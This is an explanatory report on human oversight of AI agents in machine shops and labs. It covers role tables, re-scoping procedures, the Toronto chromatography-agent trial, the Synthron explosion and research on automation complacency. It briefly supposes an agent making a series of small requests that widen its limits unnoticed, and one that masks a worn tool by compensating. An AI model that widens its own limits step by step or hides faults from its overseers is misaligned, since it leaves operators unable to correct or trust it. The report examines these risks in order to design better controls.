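Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends dividing authority by type of decision, with a named person responsible for each type. It draws largely on interviews with software companies, so it is informed opinion rather than evidence. It notes that stopping a machine can be harmless during a planned changeover but disastrous during a time-sensitive process. It also argues that an agent's authority should shrink automatically when conditions or the quality of its data change.

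The table at the end of this section is a proposal for the bracket cell, which no standard prescribes and nobody has tested. The process engineer is the production engineer who authorised the job on Thursday. Some rules apply whatever a person's role:

- Anyone in the workshop, including a visitor, may press the red emergency stop.
- Nobody may restart the cell while a technician's personal lock is on the power switch.
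- Each person who can permit a restart needs a named and trained deputy for every shift.
- In a small workshop one person may fill several roles, but nobody may be the only person to approve their own request for a change that affects safety.

The agent may stop the cell because it might notice a fault before anyone else, and a needless stop usually does little harm. It is not allowed to undo a stop that a person has made. The AI supplier might learn of a fault from its other customers, but it can't see whether a cutter is in the metal, so it should disconnect the agent only through the handover that the plant has tested.

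| Role | Approve | Stop | Restart | Re-scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Routine requests within the scope, such as a refill of blanks | Yes, at any time | After a minor stop whose cause is known and cleared | May narrow the task, for example by lowering the feed |
| Process engineer | The job, its plan and its exit movements | Yes | After a process fault or an unexplained stop, once someone has inspected the cell | May widen the task within the safety limits |
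| Safety engineer | The safety limits and the safety of the exits | Yes | Must agree after an injury, a near miss or a fault in a safety device | Must agree to any change that affects people's safety |
| Manager | The budget and the order's priority | Yes | No, but appoints the deputies | May request a new quantity or deadline, which the process engineer must accept |
| AI supplier | No | May disconnect the agent through the tested handover | No, but reports when the software is repaired | No, and must announce any change to the model so that the engineer can review the job |
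| The agent | No | May hold the job or make a normal stop | No, except from its own hold when the cause is on an agreed list and has cleared | May only request a change |

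## Re-scoping: changing a task that has already been authorised

Re-scoping changes the limits of a task that has already been authorised. It takes less work than authorising a new job, because earlier work carries over. If a customer increases an order from 200 brackets to 300, or a supplier runs out of the alloy, the finished brackets still count towards the order, and the engineer's earlier checks still cover anything the change doesn't affect. Re-scoping is also easy to do badly, because anyone with access can enter a new number in a running job without asking why the original limit was set.

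### Adjustments, retries and new tasks

Many changes in a running cell need no new decision.

| What happens | Kind of change | New decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lowers the feed from 2,000 to 1,700 mm a minute | Adjustment within limits | No |
| The gripper drops a blank and the agent picks it up again | Retry | No, if it repeats the same action and counts against the same budget |
| The agent asks to cut at 2,500 mm a minute | Re-scoping | Yes, on that limit and whatever depends on it |
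| The customer also wants hinges, to another drawing | New task | Yes, on everything |

The line between re-scoping and a new task is partly a matter of convenience. If most of the checks behind the original authorisation would still hold, re-scoping saves work. If hardly any would, the engineer may as well close the job and authorise another, and then nobody inherits an old assumption by accident. (The EU's machinery regulation also ties some duties to a machine's "defined task", so the choice may have legal consequences.)

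A change can narrow the task, widen it, or do both at once. It is a pure narrowing only if it removes some of the permitted ways of doing the job and adds none. If it adds any, it needs the same care as a widening, however many it removes.

Narrowing the scope, which an operator can usually do alone, can also cause problems. Removing "unload" from the permitted actions mid-cycle leaves a bracket stuck in the clamp. Bringing the deadline forward, which looks like narrowing, pushes the agent to save time by changing whatever the scope doesn't limit. In the bracket job, that is the depth of cut.

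The risk also depends on who wants the change. When the agent proposes one, the engineer gets a request and can refuse it, but a series of small requests can each seem reasonable compared with the last and still add up to a large change. Ten approved increases of 5% would take the feed from 2,000 to nearly 3,260 mm a minute, so the screen should show every request against the limit that the engineer first authorised. When a person wants the change, that person is often also entitled to approve it, so there may be no request for anyone to refuse. This makes it easier to skip the review altogether, as happened in a recent laboratory trial.

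### Twenty minutes after approval, in Toronto

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) put an agent in charge of measurements on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass. The chemists wanted to know which of six oxidants, at which dose, produced the largest amount of an organic dye. People pipetted the reactions by hand into 28 wells of a plate. The agent then chose which well to inject, interpreted the result and picked the next one.

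Before the campaign began, the software showed the researcher a card to approve or deny. The approval covered the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the wells the agent could use and a budget of 20 injections. If the researcher had denied the plan, it would have stayed a draft that the agent could revise and resubmit. The researcher also had to switch on a separate control called "Agent execution". After that, the agent could make injections within the approved limits without further sign-off.

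The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls in the main campaign room. Only one was due to missing permission, when the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had switched on agent execution. The agent then posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to deal with. Two refusals stopped the agent from starting a campaign that already existed, which would have created a second set of limits for the same experiment. The other nine had causes such as repeated calls, wells already in the queue, a full queue, or an instrument in use by another session.

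All twelve came in the first 52 minutes. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. The campaign gave usable data from 26 of the 28 wells and found potassium permanganate to be by far the best oxidant. A separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result. This is good evidence that an agent can work through the night on a low-risk instrument, but weaker evidence about the limits, because no request failed the checks on method, wells and budget.

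About twenty minutes after the approval, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the budget from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new budget was entered directly in the campaign record, outside the approval step. The software had blocked the agent from creating a second set of limits, but a person could still change the first set this way. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design.

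That request widened the task by giving the agent ten more injections, but narrowed it by taking away the agent's freedom to decide which wells to skip. How well the agent made that decision was one of the things worth testing, so the researchers later had to test it in a simulation that replayed the stored measurements.

The physical risk was small because each injection used a fraction of a microlitre from a plate already in the instrument. The campaign finished on exactly 20 injections, so the old budget would have covered it. The researcher asked only afterwards for two failed wells to be queued again, which would have exceeded 20, but neither ran. The software refused one because someone was operating the instrument directly (a thirteenth refusal, not included in the count), and the log records no further injection of the other.

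Even so, the software was enforcing a budget of 30, while the only budget anyone had approved through the interface was 20. An auditor comparing the two couldn't have told whether the researcher had made a sensible change or someone had tampered with the budget.

The replays suggest another reason to treat a budget as more than a ceiling. Raising it can change how an agent works long before the agent nears the limit. Under tight budgets, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. With 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. That result comes from a single run, so it may not be typical.

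Nobody used the Stop control or the emergency stop during the campaign, so the trial provides no evidence of how well they work. The button labelled "E-STOP" blocks new submissions and prevents new results from waking the agent, but it lets an injection already under way finish. That is reasonable for a seven-minute chromatography run, but it means the button is not an emergency stop in the machine-safety sense.

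### Management of change in chemical plants

Chemical plants have handled this problem for decades through a process called "management of change". The United States has required it since 1992 under 29 CFR 1910.119(l), part of the federal process-safety rule. That rule applies to plants holding large quantities of dangerous chemicals, so for the bracket cell it can serve only as a model.

The text in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the government's online edition, requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before any such change, the employer has to address five matters:

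- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- the changes it requires in operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorise it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up, and update the written procedures and safety information.

The duty has one exemption, for a "replacement in kind", which the rule defines as a replacement that satisfies the design specification. Swapping a worn pump for one that meets the same specification needs no review. However, a vaguer specification exempts more substitutions. If the bracket job's scope lists only "an end mill", a cheap uncoated cutter qualifies, whereas a scope that gives the diameter, coating and number of teeth would exclude it.

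An appendix in eCFR, which is guidance and not binding, makes the same distinction as the first row of the table above. Operators need flexibility to run the process safely within its established limits, and anything outside them needs review and approval. The appendix lists new raw materials, different production rates, unavailable equipment and revised computer programs as possible sources of change. On that reading, a new version of the agent's model would also be a change, even if nobody changed the task's scope.

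According to the appendix, temporary changes have caused catastrophes. Its advice is to put a time limit on each one, because temporary changes tend to become permanent, and to check afterwards that everything is back in its original state. A feed limit raised for one late order is an obvious candidate for both.

A small increase in an order shows what can happen without such a review. In January 2006, a customer of Synthron, a chemical company with 17 employees in Morganton, North Carolina, ordered 12% more of an acrylic polymer than a standard batch would produce. According to CSB's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), the plant superintendent scaled up the recipe to avoid the extra time and effort of two half-size batches. He put almost all of the additional monomer, the reactive ingredient, into the reactor's first charge. The plant was also short of one solvent,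 so he and the manager replaced half of the missing amount with a solvent that boils at a higher temperature.

Together, the changes raised the amount of monomer in the reactor by 45% and the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times that of the standard recipe. This was more heat than the reactor's condenser could remove. The reaction ran away, and solvent vapour filled the building and exploded, killing one worker, injuring 14 people and destroying the plant.

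Synthron did carry out a limited review. The managers asked the plant chemist, who had been there for three weeks, about the solvents, and the chemist estimated that the mixture's boiling point would rise by about 1 °C. CSB investigators measured a rise of almost 5 °C for the whole altered mixture. Nobody had considered what the extra monomer would do, alone or in combination with the solvents. A reviewer who is asked about only one of several changes will probably assess only that change.

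There have been other cases like Synthron. IChemE lists a larger batch size, with inadequate management of change, among the root causes of an incident at Grimsby in 1992. *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes another plant that scaled up without following its change procedures. Investigators studied these cases because they ended badly, so the cases can't show how often an informal change does harm. Most informal changes probably pass unnoticed. Synthron also had no high-pressure alarm and no automatic emergency cooling, either of which might have saved the plant despite the bad recipe.

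### Recipes, and who may edit a running batch

Management of change is a procedure for the whole plant. For a single running job, batch manufacturers rely on the four recipe levels of ISA-88, the batch-production standard on which PackML is based. A general recipe describes how the company makes a product, and a site recipe adapts it to one location. A master recipe fits it to a type of production line, and a control recipe is the copy that the plant executes for one batch. GlobalSpec's *Design Patterns for Flexible Manufacturing* compares the master recipe to an original paper document and the control recipe to a photocopy made for each batch. Under ISA's *Batch Control* (1995), a plant may leave out the general and site recipes but not the master or control recipe, and the scheme works at any degree of automation.

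For the brackets, the master recipe would be the proven method of making one, and the control recipe would be the scope of Thursday's job. The engineer can then re-scope Thursday's job without changing how the workshop makes brackets next month. The split also gives people different powers over the recipes. Research and development groups mostly manage the general and site recipes, according to MAVTech Global's *Addressing Batch Process Control with S88 Recipes*, which says their changes often fail to reach the people running batches. Operators usually work only with the control recipe. In the product described in GE Vernova's *Using Master and Control Recipes*, the plant can bar operators from changing the control recipe or let them change it within preset limits, but they can never change the batch size from their window.

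Commercial batch software also keeps the copy separate from the original. Once a batch has started, edits to the stored recipe don't affect it, according to AVEVA's *Control Recipes*. Any change to the running batch has to be made openly, in that batch. But the same page warns that changes to the materials database or the plant model may still affect a running batch, and recommends ending all batches before updating the model. In the bracket cell, the equivalent would be a shared tool library. Someone who corrects the end mill's maximum speed there for another job might re-scope the bracket job without opening it.

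Locks on individual values can fail in a similar way. COPA-DATA's *the "changeable in control recipe" property is not synchronized* describes a defect that has since been fixed. When an engineer marked a value in a template as unchangeable, operations already created from that template kept the old setting.

The most detailed model for a mid-run change is in the manuals of Rockwell Automation, an American maker of control systems. *Parameter deviation signature requests* describes three policies for when someone tries to set a value outside its limits. The software can reject the change, ask for one or more electronic signatures, or ignore the limit. When signatures are required, the old value stays in force until everyone has signed. Until then, a second change to the same value fails, and cancelling any signature cancels the whole change. *Set parameter signature request* explains that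 a plant can also require a signature for changes within the limits.

These rules stop a value from taking effect half-approved and stop two people from changing the same limit at once without knowing it, both of which the Toronto interface allowed. The rules apply to one value at a time, though, so they wouldn't have caught Synthron's combination of changes.

### Four changes to the bracket job

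Raising the quantity from 200 brackets to 300 changes one number in the scope, but it also affects the schedule, material and tooling. At six minutes each, the extra hundred need ten more hours of cutting, which reduces the slack before Friday's deadline from twelve hours to two. The 210 blanks won't be enough, and the end mill may wear out before the job ends. The change widens the scope, but it is easy to check because each cut is the same as before. In a reactor, a bigger batch means more heat in the same vessel, which is a good reason to fix the size at the start. In Rockwell Automation's *Create a control recipe*, the operator enters the batch scale at that point. The engineer could equally authorise a separate job for the extra hundred brackets.

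A second milling machine is harder to classify. If the first machine breaks down and an identical one takes over, this may count as a replacement in kind, provided the specification covers the machine's accuracy and guards as well as its model number. The scope still has to change, because a control recipe names particular equipment. An example from Industrial Ontologies Foundry's *control recipe* lists reactor JR-102 and centrifuge C-301, and an approval for one reactor shouldn't carry over to another by default. If the second machine works alongside the first, the change plainly widens the scope. The robot has to reach a new place, where people may be used to standing, and the operator has one more machine to watch.

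Extending a deadline also widens the authorisation, because it gives the agent more time to run the machine. Moving the deadline from Friday at 16:00 to Monday at 12:00 adds 68 hours, most of them over a weekend when the workshop is empty. The engineer can grant the extra time and still forbid cutting between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Switching to the harder alloy affects the most. It increases the forces on the cutter and the clamp, so the speeds, tools and clamp pressure all need to be rechecked. If the specification names the first alloy, the switch is never a replacement in kind. Rockwell's software doesn't allow this sort of change in the middle of a batch, because the material determines which equipment and stock the step uses (Rockwell Automation, *SetParm*). In a machining cell, however, each blank is a separate piece, so the engineer can switch alloys between brackets.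 The engineer could also reasonably close the job and open a new one, but re-scoping keeps the count towards 200 and the record of the cutter's wear in one place.

### The harder alloy, step by step

The procedure below is a proposal that combines these practices, and its figures are invented. At 15:50 on Thursday the customer phones to say the remaining brackets must be made from a harder aluminium alloy, which the workshop has in stock.

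1. **Hold at a safe point.** The cell finishes its 80th bracket at 16:00 and then holds, with the clamp empty, the spindle stopped and the robot clear. From this moment the server passes on no commands from the agent.
2. **Record the machine's state.** The record includes 80 good brackets, 130 unused blanks of the first alloy, the wear on each tool, the program in the machine's memory, and every queued command and open request.
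3. **Show the old and new limits side by side.** The agent may draft the new limits, but the comparison comes from the stored versions and not from the agent's summary.
4. **Repeat the checks.** The engineer simulates the new program and checks the clamp, the coolant and the tool life for the new set of limits as a whole.
5. **Obtain the entitled person's decision.** Under the division of roles proposed earlier, this is the process engineer, joined by the safety engineer if the change affects anyone's safety.
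6. **Issue a new version.** Version 2 carries the time, the names and the reason. The agent, the server and the machine's controller all switch to it, and the night operator hears about it before the cell restarts.
7. **Cancel pending approvals under version 1.** Someone also empties the queues and takes the old blanks out of the rack.
8. **Resume.** A person gives a separate start command. The cell makes one bracket and holds again until someone has measured it.

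Step 1 has a precedent in batch software. According to Sepasoft's *Active Step*, an operator can move a batch to a different step only in manual mode, and only when the current step has finished, stopped or aborted. Waiting for a bracket to finish takes at most six minutes. If the change is a response to danger, the operator should use the approved exit immediately.

The comparison in step 3 could look like this.

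| Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 200 brackets to one drawing | The same, with 80 made and 120 to come |
| Material | 210 blanks of the first alloy | 126 blanks of the harder alloy, none of the first |
| Spindle speed | Up to 12,000 revolutions a minute | Up to 8,000 |
| Cutting feed | Up to 2,000 mm a minute | Up to 1,400 |
| Depth of cut | No limit | Up to 1.5 mm |
| Clamp pressure | At least 60 bar | At least 75 bar |
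| Tools | A face mill, an end mill and a drill | The same types, with a new end mill |
| Machines and actions | One mill and its robot, six actions | Unchanged |
| Finish by | Friday 16:00 | Unchanged |

Every cutting limit that changes becomes stricter, but the change still widens the scope of the task, because version 1 permitted no cutting in the harder alloy. A screen that coloured stricter limits green would mislead the engineer into thinking the scope had narrowed.

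The table should also include the unchanged rows. AVEVA sells a useful tool that compares two recipes and reports the differences, but it can't reveal a value that should have changed and didn't. In this example, that value could be the deadline. At eight minutes per bracket in the harder alloy, 120 brackets take 16 hours. If the cell resumes at 17:00 on Thursday, it finishes at 09:00 on Friday, so the old deadline still works. At twelve minutes per bracket, the job would take 24 hours and miss the deadline.

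If the engineer says no in step 5, version 1 remains in force, so the engineer also has to say whether the cell continues, holds or aborts. If nobody answers, the cell stays on hold.

Steps 6 and 7 belong together because an old approval can remain in force after a revision, as it did in the banking tests by Deng and colleagues. Every approval and command can carry the version number, much like the counter that D'Agati and colleagues used, so that the machine's controller rejects any with an old number. Automation World's *Properly Using A Recipe Lifecycle Management System* similarly advises that several versions of a recipe may exist, but only one should have the status "released to manufacturing". At 16:45, the controller would then reject a permit for face-milling blank 81 at 2,000 mm a minute, even if the permit had been valid for a whole shift.

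### An hour's delay against a quiet edit

The hold in this example lasts an hour, long enough to make ten brackets at the old speed. Suppose it costs €100 in idle machine time and staff time, and a collision costs €9,900 as before. The procedure then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about one percentage point. A reduction that large seems likely for an alloy that nobody has cut in this cell before, but very unlikely for five extra brackets in the old alloy, where the full procedure would waste an hour.

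The amount of review should therefore depend on the change. The eCFR guidance suggests that an authorised person with a checklist may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may need a hazard evaluation and approval from operations, maintenance and safety. In the bracket cell, an operator could lower the feed immediately and leave a one-line record.

The delay can also be shorter than the time the procedure takes. If the customer still wants the brackets that the cell is making, the engineer can work through steps 3 to 5 while the cell continues under the old scope, and hold it only for the switch. For a chemical process, this may be safer as well as cheaper, since the Torrance refinery exploded during a hold. It doesn't help in the alloy example, because every bracket made in the meantime would be scrap.

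People will edit a task informally if the procedure for amending it is too slow, and they have no other option if there is no procedure. The Toronto researcher needed to change the budget after twenty minutes, and completing a card that read "20 injections → 30, reason, approve" would have taken a few seconds. Builders of such systems should expect users to need amendments from the first day.

Some people will still edit the record directly, so the software should check for such edits. Each time the agent submits a command, the server can compare the limits it is enforcing with the latest approved version and hold the job if they differ. In Toronto, this check would have caught the new budget at the next injection.

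## Automation complacency: the experiments and the dispute

People have to notice that something is wrong with a job before they can decide to stop, refuse or re-scope it. In the bracket cell, the operator who should notice also looks after two other cells and has an agent that is nearly always right, so the operator will probably check the agent's work less and less. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Psychologists have studied it mainly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, and they still disagree about whether it causes missed faults or is just a name for them.

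### Telling complacency from its neighbours

Suppose the end mill wears down on Thursday afternoon, and the brackets come out 0.2 mm too thick for two hours before anyone reacts. At least four things could explain the delay.

| Explanation | What the operator did | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Measured nothing all afternoon, although regular checks were worth their cost | Fewer competing tasks, or a fixed time for each check |
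| Automation bias | Read the agent's message that the tool was fine, and accepted it instead of measuring a bracket | Measuring before reading the agent's diagnosis |
| Justified trust | Checked as often as the risk warranted, but the fault began just after a check | A sensor, if the loss is large enough to pay for one |
| Lost skill | Measured a bracket, saw the error and couldn't work out how to correct it | Practice |

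Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which the operator does nothing because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which the operator does something wrong because the system advised it, such as replacing a good drill. Errors of omission are hard to tell from complacency because in both cases the operator didn't check.

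Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency is a way of behaving. An operator may distrust the agent and still not check it because another cell has jammed. An operator who trusts a reliable machine may be right to check it rarely. Lost skill is a separate problem, because an operator who can't correct a fault gains little from spotting it early.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation weakens the people who supervise it. The five-page paper discusses chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

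1. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate. The operator gets the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, along with the job of watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. A practised operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. A novice overshoots, and the process swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again.
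3. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge of the process. People remember such knowledge by using it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute.
4. Good decisions also depend on a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act suddenly has no such picture.
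5. A takeover usually happens when something is wrong. The operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload than average.
6. Watching doesn't keep a person ready. Even highly motivated people can't keep their eyes usefully on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.

Automation therefore gives the operator a task that only someone in active control could do well. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

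She also argues that an operator can't verify each of a computer's decisions in real time, because the plant installed the computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. She finds it odd to rely on human judgement to approve decisions if the plant didn't trust it to make them.

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment. Earlier studies support its claims about novices and attention, while much of the rest is reasoning from what psychologists knew about memory, and some is anecdote, such as the plant where managers had to be present at night to keep operators from switching the process to manual. The reasoning holds up well, but one of its predictions takes a generation to test. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.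 A machinist who has cut metal for twenty years may supervise the bracket agent very well, but a successor who has only supervised agents may not. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits her paper, makes the same point about monitoring, since an unskilled monitor wouldn't know what to look for.

Her argument about checking decisions applies less well to brackets than to chemicals. The operator can find that a bracket is 0.2 mm too thick without retracing how the agent chose a feed rate. In a reactor, the result of a bad decision may appear only when it is too late to correct. Automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it can't compensate any further. An agent that keeps adjusting for a worn tool could hide the wear in the same way, so the bracket cell operator's screen should show the size of the adjustments as well as the part's dimensions.

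To address these problems, Bainbridge recommends that systems shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap, and that automation fail in obvious ways. Operators could take manual control for a short period in each shift or, where that is impossible, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Keeping a log doesn't ensure that operators pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

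### Twenty minutes of steady automation

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured the effect in the laboratory (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

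For some participants, the automated routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. Overall, they caught roughly a third of these malfunctions, compared with about four fifths for participants whose routine kept changing.

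The steady routine had this effect even when it was steadily poor, so high reliability can't be the whole explanation. In a second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch, and they caught nearly everything regardless of how the routine behaved. The trouble came from having other work to do, which is the normal condition of an operator with three cells. (This doesn't refute the half-hour limit on attention, since the sessions were only half an hour long.)

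The researchers inferred from the number of missed malfunctions that people hadn't been checking. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, measured checking directly. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to open particular readings on the screen, so the software could record how much of the relevant evidence they viewed.

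Participants generally checked less than they needed to. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked significantly more than those who had only been told it could be wrong. When the aid later gave a false diagnosis, those who followed it tended to have checked little, though some who checked too little still avoided the mistake. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that training with wrong diagnoses increases checking than that it prevents accidents.

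A plant could copy the training cheaply. Before operators take over the bracket cell, the trainer could have the agent report that a worn tool is fine, then check whether the operators measure the part. Telling them that "the agent can make mistakes" is easier but probably less effective.

### Why attention moves elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and explained complacency and automation bias as related products of limited attention. An operator with several tasks gives most attention to those that seem to need it, and automated tasks seldom do. Each time the operator skips a check and nothing bad happens, skipping the next one feels more reasonable. A failure can reverse this trend, but only if the operator notices it.

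This account fits the 1993 results, since detection got worse only when people also had manual work to do. It also explains how a person can read a recommendation and glance at the evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure complacency. That is compatible with the process-plant experiment, because in ordinary practice with a reliable aid, skipping the check almost never does harm.

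If they are right, telling operators to be more careful will achieve little. The plant would do better to change what competes for their attention, for example by having the agent hold the job until somebody has measured a bracket. But a hold uses up machine time, so it only makes sense if the check is worth making.

### More automation, and a harder fall

The 1993 experiment compared reliable and unreliable automation of one task, while a 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments on what happens when automation does more of the task. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the meta-analysis's conclusions in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises as a system takes on more stages of the work, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lumberjack effect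 is named after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and the measures below. A value of +1 would mean that the measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 that it fell with every increase. A negative value is a bad result for performance and awareness, but a good one for workload.

| Measure | Average correlation with degree of automation |
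|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness (knowing the current state of the system) | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is much better established than the harm after a breakdown. Only nine of the experiments tested people taking over the automated task, and five of those found clearly worse results with more automation. The declines in takeover performance and situation awareness were significant at the usual 5% level in one-tailed tests (p = 0.031 and p = 0.049), but neither would have been in a two-tailed test. An average of correlations also shows only the direction of an effect, so a plant can't use it to estimate how many more faults its operators would miss.

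The harm seemed most likely to appear when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The bracket agent is well past that point, because it chooses the next step and carries it out. A system that only measured parts and displayed the trend, leaving the response to the operator, would be safer in this respect, but it would remove most of the reason for using an agent.

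### Missed faults and the standard of perfect checking

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. A sensible operator checks each machine only as often as the risk warrants, and so will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often.

The calculation is easy for a simple case, here with invented figures. Suppose the bracket cell goes wrong once in 1,000 cycles on average, and every bracket after that is bad until someone checks. A check costs €4 of the operator's time and always reveals the fault, and each bad bracket costs €20.

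Let *n* be the number of brackets between checks, *c* the cost of a check, *b* the cost of a bad bracket and *p* the chance of a failure in each cycle. Checking costs *c*/*n* per bracket. A failure is about equally likely anywhere between two checks, so it spoils (*n* + 1)/2 brackets on average. The total cost per bracket is then approximately

*K*(*n*) = *c*/*n* + *pb*(*n* + 1)/2

which is lowest when

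*n* = √(2*c*/*pb*) = √(2 × 4 / (0.001 × 20)) = √400 = 20

The operator should check every twentieth bracket, or once every two hours.

| Brackets between checks | Cost of checking, per bracket | Expected loss, per bracket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €4.00 | €0.02 | €4.02 |
| 10 | €0.40 | €0.11 | €0.51 |
| 20 | €0.20 | €0.21 | €0.41 |
| 40 | €0.10 | €0.41 | €0.51 |
| 200 (once, at the end of the job) | €0.02 | €2.01 | €2.03 |

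Checking twice or half as often as the ideal adds only ten cents per bracket. The job has just ten spare blanks, so the engineer might well pay the extra ten cents to check every ten brackets, which limits the damage from one failure to ten parts. Inspecting every bracket costs almost ten times as much as the best schedule and would leave the operator too little time for the other two cells.

An operator who keeps to the two-hour schedule can still let 20 bad brackets through if the fault starts just after a check. A manager who saw only the scrap might mistake this for complacency. That mistake is even easier to make with faults that spoil one bracket and then disappear. Each check would then have a one-in-1,000 chance of catching a €20 error, so it would save two cents on average and cost €4. The best policy would be never to check, and an operator who followed it would catch nothing. A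 low detection rate is therefore weak evidence about the operator unless the costs are known.

The same calculation can also count against the operator. If each bad bracket from the same machine cost €2,000, perhaps because it went into an aircraft, it would be best to check every second bracket, and an operator who still checked every twentieth would be seriously complacent.

The failure rate is the weakest of these assumptions, since nobody knows it for a new agent. After 300 good brackets in a row, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 1%. At 1%, the best interval between checks is about six brackets. The engineer could reasonably start there, check less often as evidence builds up, and return to frequent checks after a new alloy or a new version of the agent's model. Interlocks have to catch faults that could injure someone, whatever the checking schedule.

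*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to data from a flight simulation with one automated task. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compares people's behaviour with the strategy that has the lowest penalty. Participants with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they should have, but they improved over time. That is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should make monitoring worse. The model also implied that the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. That may be true for the penalties in that simulation, but not for the bracket cell, where the best interval depends directly on the failure rate.

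### A folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They call it a folk model, an everyday psychological idea presented as science. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

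The second charge is that complacency is a circular explanation. An accident report might say that the operator missed a worn tool because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the operator missed the tool. This explanation also blames the operator's character when the cause might be a bad screen or having two other cells to run. Dekker and Hollnagel would rather describe what people do than infer uncertain states of mind.

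Defenders of related concepts, such as trust and situation awareness, reply that researchers can measure them separately from performance, through behaviour, bodily signs and questionnaires. A similar defence works well for complacency in the process-plant experiment, which compared the readings people opened with the readings they needed, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards. The comparison could have shown that a person was not complacent, so the claim was open to disproof. The critics are right, though, that much everyday use of the word is not.

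On either view, an investigator at a plant should find out how often the operator checked, how often the plant had asked for checks, and what else needed attention at the time. If the log shows a check every two hours as instructed, the operator should not be called complacent, and the instruction may need changing.

### The nuclear simulator

Nearly all the experiments so far put people in simplified simulations for an hour or two. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) questioned whether such data should guide the design of complex workplaces. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they had expert operators do realistic control tasks in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant.

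The crews tested a pressure relief system using software that guided them through the procedures. They did this once by hand and at three increasing degrees of automation. In some scenarios a valve failed to close. Under the lumberjack model, crews with more automation should have handled the failure worse and known less about what was going on. With more automation, their performance didn't get significantly worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

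Wickens and colleagues raise five objections:

- The automation never failed. The valve belonged to the plant, and the software that guided the crews kept working, so it is no surprise that more of its help did no harm.
- The awareness test asked which readings mattered. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators' own ratings did show the expected trend, with more of a sense of being out of the loop as automation increased.
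- With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between good days and bad ones.

The objection about the valve is the strongest, and it suggests that both sides may be right about different events. If the clamp in the bracket cell leaks and the agent reports it correctly, the operator is probably better off with the agent than without it. But if the agent misreads the pressure and reports that all is well, the operator may be worse off than someone who had been watching the gauge. We can't infer what happens in the second case from a study of the first.

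Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and they call its application there an open question, which seems fair. The nuclear study is also a reason not to assume that less automation is always safer, since operators who must carry out every step of a procedure by hand have less time to think about the plant.
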